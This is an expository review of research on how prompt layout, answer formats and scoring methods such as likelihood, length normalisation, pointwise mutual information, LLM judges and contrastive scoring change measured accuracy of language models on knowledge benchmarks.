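*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only the layout of the prompt. The researchers wrote a grammar that generates plausible layouts by changing the separator after a label such as "Passage", the spacing between fields, the capitals in the labels and the numbering of the options. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they sampled ten layouts and kept the solved examples fixed. Across several Llama 2 and Falcon models, the median gap between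 the best and worst layouts was 7.5 accuracy points. The largest gap for the Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters was 76 points.

A single formatting change could alter accuracy substantially. In one task, where the model sorted passages into four types of stereotype, accuracy was 4.3% with the labels "passage:" and "answer:" and 82.6% without the colons. In another task, changing the labels from capitals to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

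An item counted as correct if the reference answer had the highest probability among the valid options, so probability lost to tokens outside those options cannot explain the errors. An accuracy of 4.3% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so with the colons in place the model must have ranked wrong labels above the correct one quite consistently.

Sclar and colleagues also scored answers by checking whether the model's written output begins with the expected answer. Under this rule, 24% of single layout changes shifted accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 11% under ranking. Part of the difference probably comes from layouts that move probability away from the answer options, so that the model writes something else. This fits the view of some researchers that prompt sensitivity is largely a scoring artifact, but the 11% of layout changes that shift accuracy under ranking do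 change which option the model ranks highest.

The models in this study date from 2023 or earlier. Larger models still showed the effect. Across 320 layouts per task, Llama 2 70B had a median gap of 17.1 points when scored by ranking. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, but the researchers could score only its written output. Changing the layout could also reverse which of two models did better. If either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led the other by at least 2 points in one layout, it had about a 14% chance of trailing by at least 2 points in another.

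### Training on several formats

A model can learn to depend less on the prompt. When Sanh and colleagues increased the number of training prompts from one per dataset to an average of 5.7, median accuracy rose on 8 of 11 test datasets, and the spread between prompts narrowed on 7. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) similarly trained models on several formats, including a written blank.

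The researchers started with six multiple-choice benchmarks in English and Chinese. They used language models to rewrite each question as a true/false statement, a sentence with one written blank and an open question, with three paraphrases per format. Other models checked the rewrites, which left 11,842 items. The researchers held back 2,366 for testing and counted a format as solved if the model answered at least two of the three paraphrases correctly.

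The main model was GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The researchers tested it untrained and after several kinds of further training:

| Further training | Multiple choice | True/false | Written blank | Open question | All four solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| All items in four formats | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 19.6% |
| Random 30% of items in four formats | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% | 17.0% |
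| Most format-sensitive 30% in four formats | 51.1% | 73.9% | 28.4% | 30.7% | 17.8% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% | 12.1% |

In the two 30% versions, the other items stayed in multiple-choice form. The multiple-choice-only version had the same number of training examples as these two, so it can be compared fairly with them. The version trained on all items in four formats used about twice as many examples.

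Before any further training, the written blank scored less than 2 points below the open question. The gap between these two formats and the two that the model can answer by guessing was much larger. Random guessing would solve half of the true/false items, so the 76.7% of items that GLM4-9B solved in at least one format is a generous estimate of what it knew. Some of the difference between formats may also come from the rewriting, because human annotators judged that only about 92% of the rewrites in a sample kept the intended answer.

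GLM4-9B wrote its answers freely, so it could put a full stop or a few introductory words before an answer without losing credit. Three other language models graded the answers, and this automatic scoring agreed with human graders on about 95% of a sample. The small gap between blank and question shows that a written blank need not be much harder than a question when the tester does not read a probability at one fixed point. The experiment did not measure the probability of the reference answer, so the size of the gap directly after the underscores is unknown.

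Training on all items in four formats raised the fill-in-the-blank score by nearly 8 points and the open-question score by about as much. The test items did not appear in the training set in any format, so the model could not have memorised their answers. It may have become better at recalling what it knew, or at giving a definite answer when no options are available, but we cannot tell which from graded text. Some items also need calculation rather than recall. One example in the rewriting instructions asks for a country's net exports, given its income, spending and an investment formula.

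Multiple-choice training improved multiple-choice accuracy by more than 5 points but lowered the blank score from 24.8% to 22.6%, or about 50 fewer correct answers. The open-question score stayed at 26.6%. The model probably didn't lose knowledge, since that should have lowered the open-question score too. The training seems to have made the model slightly worse at handling blanks, perhaps because the model had practised giving option letters.

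Larger models were more consistent. Without further training, GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of the items in all four formats, more than the 9-billion-parameter model solved after further training. Among Llama 3.1 models, the share was 6.7% at 8 billion parameters and 15.3% at 70 billion. Higher accuracy explains part of this increase, but among items that a model solved in at least one format, the share it solved in all four also roughly doubled with size in both families. Current frontier models, which this study did not test, may be more consistent still. Liu and colleagues compared finished models, while a six-format study of training checkpoints tracks how the differences between formats change as a model learns.

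### Questions and unfinished sentences

A question and an unfinished sentence can give similar results when both lead naturally to the answer. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats using short stories about what a character believes. In one story, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The unfinished version ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the correct next word is "garage".

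The researchers tested 41 open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families on unfinished sentences. They then gave the 21 models trained to follow instructions a version with the question "Where does David think the wine is?" and the opening words of the reply, "David thinks the wine is in the". They therefore scored both versions after the same words.

Average accuracy was 59.4% for unfinished sentences and 62% for questions. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the best models did no better on questions. The question version also put the text into each model's chat format, which may explain some of the gain.

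Trott and colleagues scored models by the difference between the log probabilities of "garage" and "fridge", so the answer mass cancels. A model that gave "garage" a probability of 0.002 and "fridge" 0.001 would get the same score as one that gave them 0.6 and 0.3. The scores differed little between the two versions, so the models' preference between the two words was fairly stable, but these scores would not reveal a large change in answer mass. The task also tests reasoning about a story, so it is only indirect evidence about stored facts.

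Some versions of the same stories ended with "thinks the book is in the" and others with "looks for the book in the". With "thinks", the models on average leaned more towards the object's original place. So did the 613 people who took the test, and the effect in them was about as large as in a typical model. The change of wording looks harmless, but "thinks" may hint that the belief is false, so a model that reacts to it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

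### Why log probabilities move between similar prompts

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for the cause of such changes in the model's *hidden states*, the vectors that represent the text at each layer. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let y be the answer token. If the two vectors are close, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

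ln P(y | h₁) − ln P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient, which describes how strongly the log probability reacts to a small change in each number of h₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the difference is then at most

‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The log probability can barely change if the two hidden states are almost the same. Liu and Chu compared twelve templates on 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and measured the probability of the correct option letter. They tested 11 small models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, each with at most 4 billion parameters.

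The distance between hidden states grew from layer to layer, rising from near zero to about 70 in Llama 3.2 3B. The gradient shrank in later layers, but its product with the distance still increased. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Sclar and colleagues had found a related pattern in Llama 2 7B. A simple classifier could identify which of ten layouts a prompt used from the model's last hidden state, with at least 98% accuracy on all 31 tasks.

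The bound is weaker evidence than it may seem. A high upper limit does not mean the change will be large, and a first-order approximation is reliable only for nearby points. In one check, Liu and Chu replaced the option letter with a random digit. This raised the bound, but the actual change in log probability became smaller.

While a model processed one prompt, they also replaced its hidden state at one layer with the hidden state from the other prompt. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 before the replacement, or a twelvefold difference in probability if the logarithm is natural. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the layers, and to 0.73 at three quarters. This is evidence that the hidden states help cause the difference. But the replacement state comes from the prompt used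 for comparison, so we would expect the difference to shrink somewhat in any model.

Answer mass may explain part of the original differences. Some of the twelve templates end in "Answer:", while others stop after the last option, where a letter is a less obvious continuation. For nearly all the models, the answer token's raw score also varied more with the template than with the question.

Liu and Chu came close to testing this explanation by repeating the measurement for a wrong option letter. The log-probabilities of the correct and wrong letters changed by similar amounts, as they would if the whole answer mass rose or fell. However, they compared absolute changes, which drop the sign. If both letters lose 2 nats, the answer mass has fallen but the model's preference between them is the same. If the correct letter loses 2 nats and the wrong one gains 2, the preference has shifted by 4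 nats. The absolute changes are the same in both cases, so signed changes are needed to distinguish them.

Of the edits, typing errors usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenization, since a typing error can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact.

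### Output templates and copied placeholders

The blank in a prompt can also be a placeholder in a template for the reply, such as the word "answer" in square brackets. The model is supposed to replace the placeholder but may copy it instead. Parikh (2026) found such copies in an experiment on a different question, reported in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*. The 44 models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, each received 31 short prompts such as "Name a tree". The prompts first asked for one word, then for the word in JSON, XML, YAML, CSV or square brackets.

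Some replies repeated the placeholder "answer" or "word", or gave the category itself, such as "city" when the prompt asked for a city. Parikh counted these as failed replies and removed them. Most were in the CSV or bracket format. Parikh gives no separate figure for how often models copied, but removing the copies changed the average score for brackets by only 0.03 bits, which suggests they were rare.

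Copying has the same effect on a probability score as a full stop after a blank. In a free-form test, the grader would also mark the copy as wrong, unless they treated it as a failure to answer.

Two models in the panel, Granite and MythoMax, produced valid CSV, the requested format, only about 1% of the time. Their invalid replies made their word choices look unusually original until Parikh restricted the comparison to models that followed the format.

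Parikh's main result is that asking for JSON made models' valid answers more conventional. Parikh scored how unusual each model's answers were compared with those of the other models, and the score fell by 0.22 bits on average. When the prompt was "Pick a word", JSON raised the share of "serendipity" replies from 41% to 64%. Asked for a colour 20 times in each format, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean in ordinary chat and always did in JSON. One version of GPT-5.6 chose mango in all 20 chat replies and apple in all 20 JSON replies.

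The scores leave out failed replies, so they describe how a model distributes its choices among answers rather than how often it answers. In terms of the two-part loss, the format changed the shares within the answer mass. For the 36 models that allowed it, Parikh also used software to enforce the JSON structure as well as requesting it. The average score fell by only another 0.03 bits, which supports this interpretation.

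None of these prompts has a wrong answer, so the changes are not failures of knowledge. A format can more easily change a model's choice between mango and apple than its answer that Paris is the capital of France, because a model that knows the capital has no equally good alternative. Parikh's results show that the output format still affects current models' answers, but not how much it affects the probability of a single correct answer.

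## Experiments that change the scoring rule

Changing the prompt can change the model's predictions as well as its score. To isolate the effect of the scoring rule, researchers keep the model and the questions the same and change only how they score the responses.

### The case for likelihood scoring

Likelihood scoring takes little compute and works on models that cannot yet follow instructions, so it is useful for small models and for models early in training. Suppose the probability of the right option rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 while a wrong option stays at 0.02. The model still ranks the wrong option first, so its accuracy hasn't changed, but its loss on the right option has fallen by 4.6 nats.

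Developers also change the scoring rule when they choose training data. Full-size training runs are too expensive for testing every option, so they experiment on small models, which often answer maths, code and multiple-choice questions no better than chance. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) faced this problem while developing the open models described in *Olmo 3*, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. In experiments with models of up to about 1 billion parameters, they replaced accuracy with the loss on the benchmarks' reference answers. They checked this choice on 25 small models and 70 other open models. The loss gave a usable signal for small models, and accuracy on the full benchmarks still had room to rise for large ones.

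They report the loss in *bits per byte*:

bits per byte = loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes in the answer)

Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. Most English letters take one byte and "í" takes two, so "Brasília" has nine bytes, and its loss of 0.56 nats comes to 0.09 bits per byte. If another tokenizer kept the word as one token and the model gave it the same probability, the loss per token would double from 0.28 to 0.56 nats, but the bits per byte would stay the same. *Byte Language Models* (2026) therefore uses bits per byte to compare models with different tokenizers fairly. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports it for 19 tasks because it remains informative when multiple-choice accuracy is near chance.

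The likelihood of the correct answer also follows training compute (the amount of calculation spent on training) more closely than accuracy does. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, calculated how strongly scores on each question correlated with compute, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the log-likelihood of the correct choice had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the probability of the correct choice by the total probability of all the listed choices, the share of questions above 0.75 dropped to 40%. Accuracy followed compute even less closely.

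Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the drop to the probabilities of the wrong choices. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four choices a probability of 0.4. The model gets the question right if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6. To predict accuracy, a researcher therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong choice on each question, and these probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude even when the probability of the correct choice is the same.

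More compute usually raised the probability of the wrong choices along with that of the right one. Part of the steady improvement in likelihood may therefore come from a larger answer mass, as models learn what kind of text should follow the prompt. The correct choice's share of the probability on the listed choices is closer to a measure of knowledge, but it changed less regularly with compute. A developer who compares two models by their loss on reference answers has the same problem. The model trained on more quizzes may assign more probability to answers of any kind after "Answer:", and so have a lower loss without having more knowledge.

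### Direct probabilities and prompted judgments

Another argument for likelihoods is that a model may fail to report in words what its probabilities show. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested this with three Flan-T5 models and three models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. For example, with the sentence "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large wings", they measured the probability of "wings" directly after the unfinished sentence, and also after prompts that asked the model which word was most likely to come next.

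They ran four experiments of this kind:

- predicting the last word of a sentence;
- choosing the more plausible of two last words, such as "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the";
- judging whether a single sentence is good English;
- choosing the better of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

The direct method nearly always did best. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5 model, which assigned more probability to the correct last words when given an instruction. The prompted results agreed less with the direct ones as the task and the prompt moved further from plain word prediction.

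The word-prediction result could come from a change in answer mass, since a model might start its reply with "The next word is" before giving the word. That doesn't explain the result for "arrow" and "interview", because Hu and Levy compared the probabilities of the two words with each other, so the request must have changed the model's preference between them. The models are old and received no solved examples, and most of the tasks concern grammar and plausibility rather than facts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models.

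Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompted question does not prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge of language. They compare this to the linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction for language models, arguing that their behaviour directly reflects their competence and that more time or resources would not help them recover from an error. Hu and Levy answer that a model's probabilities for plain sentences can contain the information even if the model cannot use it to answer a question about those sentences. Conversely, in a format failure after a written blank, the model answers the question correctly but gives the right answer a low direct probability, so neither method is a safe default for every prompt.

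Likelihood scoring also requires access to the model's probabilities, which developers don't always provide. OpenAI, for example, stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Without these probabilities, testers have to grade the text the model writes.

### Several wordings for one answer

A model assigns a likelihood to each exact string, but most answers can be written in several ways. If a model divides a probability of 0.81 equally among "USA", "United States" and "United States of America", each has 0.27. The loss on any one of them is then 1.31 nats, compared with 0.21 for all three together. Three equally likely wordings always add ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, to the loss on each. A rare wording can add far more, because the common ones take nearly all the probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this splitting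 its name.

In a multiple-choice test, the competition can also change which option ranks highest. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is a good answer but not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" may then get less probability than "puddle", in which case the model gets the question wrong.

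Their correction divides the probability of each option *y* after the question *x* by its probability after a short generic prompt:

score(*y*) = P(*y* | *x*) / P(*y* | generic prompt)

The generic prompt is usually the end of the full prompt. For the dataset with the whirlpool bath question, it was "? the answer is:". The logarithm of the score is a form of pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely the answer becomes when the question is included.

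Take the question of which North American country has the most people. Holtzman and colleagues report that GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above "U.S. of A.", a rare name for the right country. These invented probabilities show how the correction could reverse the wrong ranking:

| Option | After the question | After the generic prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "U.S. of A." | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 200 |
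| "Canada" | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |

"U.S. of A." is unlikely with or without the question in the prompt, but it is 200 times as likely with the question. Dividing the probability with the question by the probability without it removes the penalty for a rare name.

The same division might also reduce a loss spike after a written blank. If the generic prompt also ended in underscores, punctuation would take probability from the answer in both the numerator and the denominator, and much of the effect would cancel. Holtzman and colleagues did not test this. The ratio can exceed 1, so it is not a probability, and a tester could not use it to measure how likely the model is to give the answer.

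They tested the correction on GPT-2 and GPT-3 with 16 sets of questions. Depending on the model's size, it had the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of them. These are some of the results for the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Raw likelihood | Average log-likelihood per token | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
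| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (endings to short texts) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

With the same model and questions in each row, the corrected score raised accuracy on OpenBookQA by almost 25 points but lowered it on ARC Easy by 10 points. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, which are likely even without the question, so dividing by that likelihood removes a useful clue. In HellaSwag, GPT-2 wrote the wrong endings, and many are odd even out of context. A low likelihood after any prompt therefore suggests that an ending is wrong, and the correction removes this clue too.

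The paper reverses the items in COPA to test whether competition between wordings explains the gains. In the original, the tester compares the probabilities of "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". In the reversed version, the tester compares the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". Both options lead to the same string, so different wordings can't compete. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the log-likelihood from about −16 to −20 in the original, but left it at about −12 in the reversed version.

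Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason raw likelihood does worse than their correction. The accuracy figures support this only modestly. Averaged over the eight model sizes, the correction raised accuracy on the original COPA by 2.9 points, while reversing the items raised raw likelihood's accuracy by only 0.7 points. The largest model did slightly worse on the reversed items. Holtzman and colleagues point out that the reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden part of the gain, but the correction may also help for reasons unrelated to synonyms.

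### Length normalisation

Raw likelihood favours short answers because extra tokens cannot raise it. *Length normalisation* divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. If one answer has a single token with a probability of 0.2 and another has two tokens with 0.3 each, the raw likelihoods are 0.2 and 0.09, so the shorter answer ranks first. The average negative log-likelihoods are 1.61 and 1.20 nats per token, so after normalisation the longer answer ranks first because its average is lower.

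Holtzman and colleagues offer two explanations for why dividing the log-likelihood by length often works. Models may give too much probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, which adds up over a long answer. Length may also indicate how unlikely a string is in general. Tokenizers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally frequent, so a string of many tokens is usually rare. Dividing by length would then work roughly like the correction for generic likelihood, although that correction subtracts from the log-likelihood instead of dividing it.

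Normalisation can also create errors, because the later tokens of a long name are often easy to predict. Suppose a tokenizer keeps "Brasília" as one token and the model gives it a probability of 0.57 as the capital of Brazil. The model gives "Rio" 0.35, and then "de" and "Janeiro" 0.99 each. The total losses are 0.56 nats for "Brasília" and 1.07 for "Rio de Janeiro", so raw likelihood ranks the correct answer first. Dividing by the number of tokens gives 0.56 and 0.36, which moves "Rio de Janeiro" ahead. Dividing by the number of bytes (9 and 14) would keep "Brasília" first here, but it also favours long names with predictable endings.

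### When lost probability leaves the ranking unchanged

If the probabilities of all candidate answers fall by the same proportion, their ranking doesn't change. For example, if punctuation cuts the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.018 and that of "Lyon" from 0.05 to 0.001, "Paris" still ranks first.

Synonyms are different, because they take probability from one candidate in particular. Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out when this cannot matter. Let M be the total probability of the listed choices. Synonyms of those choices can have at most the remaining probability, 1 − M. The top choice is therefore safe if

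1 − M < P(top choice) − P(second choice)

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" and its synonyms would total 0.45, still below 0.55.

This condition assumes the worst case, so a ranking can fail it and still be right. The example with "Paris" at 0.018 and "Lyon" at 0.001 fails by a wide margin, because 0.98 of the probability lies elsewhere. But if that probability is on full stops and line breaks, none of it belongs to another name for Lyon, and "Paris" is the right choice.

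When the prompt listed the choices and included two solved examples, the condition implies that competition from synonyms could have changed no more than 5% of the predictions of models trained to follow instructions. This held for all three datasets in the study: MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

Removing the competition did not reliably make models more accurate. Wiegreffe and colleagues varied the prompt format and the number of solved examples, and measured the correlation between accuracy and the total probability of the choices. For FLAN-T5 and GPT-3 text-davinci-003, the correlation was between 0.86 and 1.00 on all three datasets. For GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, which were not trained to follow instructions, it was between −0.42 and −0.91. One possible reason is that these models had learned only to continue text, and a bare question is closer to ordinary text than a list of options.

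Holtzman and colleagues' correction also had mixed results. It always helped when the prompt did not list the choices, but when the prompt listed them, it generally reduced the accuracy of the two strongest models. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend using the correction and leaving the choices out of the prompt for models trained only to predict text. For models trained to follow instructions, they recommend a lettered list of choices and no correction. They had no pair of models that differed only in instruction training, so they could not show that this training caused the difference.

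They also describe a side effect of the correction, which stops wordings from competing for probability. An answer that fits many questions has a high probability after the generic prompt, so the correction lowers its score even when it is right.

### Grading by another model

A tester can avoid these choices by letting the model write its answer and asking a second model, the *judge*, whether the answer is correct. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) used this method to investigate how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, varying the wording of the instructions, the option labels and the way the templates asked for a response. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the model's response.

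For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the older method was to compare the likelihoods of the options, which was possible only for the four open models. Gemma-2, which has 9 billion parameters, showed the largest contrast between the two methods on ARC Challenge. Under likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between the rankings from any two templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

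An accuracy of 25% is no better than random guessing among four options, but Gemma-2 answered most of the same questions correctly when the judge scored its answers. The low scores were therefore scoring failures. Low answer mass alone doesn't explain them, because the tester compared the options with each other. A more likely cause is that some templates made the scored strings a poor match for the answer the model was about to give, for example if it was going to write a sentence before naming an option.

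The experiment had no written blanks, so its figures do not measure how much a blank affects the loss. It also changed two things at once: the model wrote an answer instead of choosing among fixed strings, and a judge replaced the comparison of likelihoods. Writing alone may have helped some models, for instance by letting them reason before they answered.

Software can sometimes replace the judge. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues extracted the answer from the model's text and used software to check whether it was mathematically equivalent to the reference. The ranking of the models was about as stable with this method (average correlation 0.959) as with the judge (0.965), because the scoring accepted different forms of the same answer.

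Stable averages can also hide changes in individual answers. To check the judge, people graded one model's responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC Challenge, 86% of the questions were either right under every template or wrong under every template, compared with only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For the rest, the template affected whether the answer was correct, even with a human grader. This agrees with Sclar and colleagues' finding that some layout changes affect which answer the model prefers. Better scoring removes much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts, but some remains because the models' answers themselves change.

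### How stable the judges are

The judge also works from a prompt, and its verdict can depend on the wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judge models on 880 items with two versions of the instructions. For example, one version asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". Judges sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers sent each version twice and subtracted a judge's agreement on identical prompts from its agreement across the two wordings. On factual statements, one Claude Haiku model always repeated its verdict when the prompt was the same and gave the same verdict under both wordings 95.6% of the time, so the change of wording lowered its agreement by 4.4 percentage points.

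Averaged over the judges, the change of wording reduced agreement by these amounts:

| Task | Loss of agreement |
|---|---|
| Rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is factually correct | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

The averages exclude judges that often gave conflicting judgments on the same prompt, because their agreement started lower and had less room to fall. After allowing for the possibility that models from the same company share weaknesses, only the losses for coherence and factual statements were clearly above the researchers' 2-point threshold. Part of the loss may also come from small differences in meaning between the paired instructions, since nobody independent had confirmed that they were equivalent.

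Bellibatlu and colleagues present their work as a follow-up to Hua and colleagues, who studied the stability of the tested models rather than of the judge. The problem is probably smaller than 5.7 points for tests with a reference answer, because Bellibatlu and colleagues' judges had to decide for themselves whether a statement was true, while Hua and colleagues' judge only had to compare a response with the correct answer. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC Challenge, average accuracies hardly changed.

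A single study usually keeps the judge's instructions the same, so the judge's sensitivity to wording would not make the tested model look unstable. That sensitivity matters when two research groups word their instructions differently and compare their results. Grading also works only if the tested model can write a usable answer. For the small models in the Olmo 3 experiments, likelihood may still be the only informative score.

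### Contrastive scoring

A tester can keep the likelihood and try to cancel the parts that have nothing to do with truth. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, published in October 2026, compare the likelihood of the same claim after two prompts. One prompt describes factual statements and the other describes non-factual ones. If q₁(*y*) and q₀(*y*) are the likelihoods of the claim *y* after these prompts, the evidence for the claim is

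E(*y*) = ln q₁(*y*) − ln q₀(*y*)

A logistic function turns the evidence into a probability that the claim is true:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(E(*y*) + *a*))

Here *a* is the logarithm of the ratio of true to false claims the tester expects, so it is 0 if the tester expects equal numbers. Suppose "Paris is the capital of France" has a loss of 12.0 nats after the factual prompt and 13.5 after the non-factual one. The evidence is 1.5 nats, which gives a probability of 0.82 when *a* is 0. Srey and colleagues normally divide the log-likelihoods by the number of tokens and average over five pairs of prompts. With seven tokens, the evidence in this example would shrink to 0.21 and the probability to 0.55, so the normalised score tends to stay near 0.5.

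The subtraction removes anything that affects both likelihoods equally. A rare name might add 5 nats to the loss after each prompt, but the difference between the two losses would stay the same. Unusual punctuation or an awkward token boundary inside the claim should also largely cancel. If the claim contained a written blank followed by the answer, the answer's low probability after the underscores might cancel too, but Srey and colleagues tested only ordinary statements.

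They describe the cancellation in terms of errors. Let ε₁ and ε₀ be the differences between the model's two log-likelihoods and the ideal ones. The error in the evidence is then ε₁ − ε₀. If the two errors have the same average and the same standard deviation σ, their correlation is ρ, and the tester has chosen *a* correctly, then

calibration error ≤ σ√(1 − ρ) / (2√2)

The calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual share of true claims. With σ = 1, the limit is 0.35 if the errors are unrelated and 0.11 if their correlation is 0.9. A high correlation is plausible because the same model scores the same words both times, but the formula doesn't show that it occurs.

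Srey and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models with up to 14 billion parameters on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. They measured how often a true claim scored higher than a false one, where guessing would give 0.5. Scoring claims by their likelihood reached 0.63 after the factual prompt alone and 0.60 after the non-factual prompt alone. Scoring them by the difference between the two likelihoods reached 0.69. A large part of each likelihood therefore had little to do with whether the claim was true. Asking the model directly and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" also reached 0.69, so the main advantage of using the difference was better calibration.

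Further training gave more direct evidence that the useful information is in the difference between the two likelihoods. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to match its scores for Hindi statements to its scores for the English translations. Its ability to separate true from false Hindi statements stayed at 0.57 when they matched both likelihoods, but rose to 0.71 when they matched only the difference.

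Contrastive scoring cannot remove an error that affects one prompt more than the other. For example, a false claim might use phrases common in encyclopedias, which would raise its likelihood mainly after the factual prompt. The method also cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. Before the extra training, it reached only 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai, averaged over all models. The calibration error in these languages was low mainly because the scores stayed close to 0.5, which is well calibrated when half the claims are true.

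The probabilities also depend on the expected share of true claims. When Srey and colleagues changed the share of false claims to as little as 10% or as much as 90% but kept *a* at 0, the calibration error rose to about 0.4. Using the correct value of *a* reduced the error to as little as 0.04, but a tester often won't know that value. Adjusting *a* would not change which claims scored highest.

The method scores a short, complete claim that the tester has written. A high score for "Paris is the capital of France" means that the model rates the sentence as more typical of true statements than of false ones. It does not show that the model would fill in "Paris" if that word were missing.

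## Evidence from training checkpoints and model internals

A format failure, as defined, can occur whether the model stores a fact once or separately for each format. If a model had learned the capital of France for questions but never for fill-in-the-blank sentences, a low score on the blank would partly be a failure of knowledge. Elhelo and colleagues looked for separate storage by following individual facts through a model's training and by searching finished models for components that support one fact in only one format.

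### When a fact appears in each format

They used 230 facts, 46 from each of five relations: a country's capital, a country's official language, a landmark's country, the city of a company's headquarters and the instrument a musician plays. They tested each fact in six formats: an unfinished sentence, a written blank, an open question, a multiple-choice item, a true/false statement and a negative multiple-choice item, such as "What is NOT the capital city of France?" They wrote ten paraphrases for each relation and format, and ran them on 105 checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training) of the open model OLMo-3-7B.

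A fact counted as present in a format when the first token of the reference answer had an average probability above 0.6 across the ten paraphrases, after a correction for guessing. A format counted as ready when at least a quarter of the facts were present in it. If all formats drew on a single store, a fact should be present in a format no later than

max(first step at which the fact is present in any other format, first step at which the format is ready)

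Open questions, for example, became ready at step 85,000, so a fact present for written blanks at step 70,000 should have been present for open questions by then.

Of the 1,380 pairs of a fact and a format, 1,031 allowed a test. In 47.9% of these, the fact was not present when expected. The figure for the larger OLMo-3.1-32B was 50.3%. The results for the smaller model differed widely by format:

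| Format | Ready at | Facts present by the expected step |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished sentence | Step 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Negative multiple choice | Step 868,000 | 41.9% |
| Written blank | Step 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Open question | Step 85,000 | 49.7% |
| True/false | Long-context stage, near the end of pretraining | 65.3% |
| Multiple choice | Step 99,000 | 72.3% |

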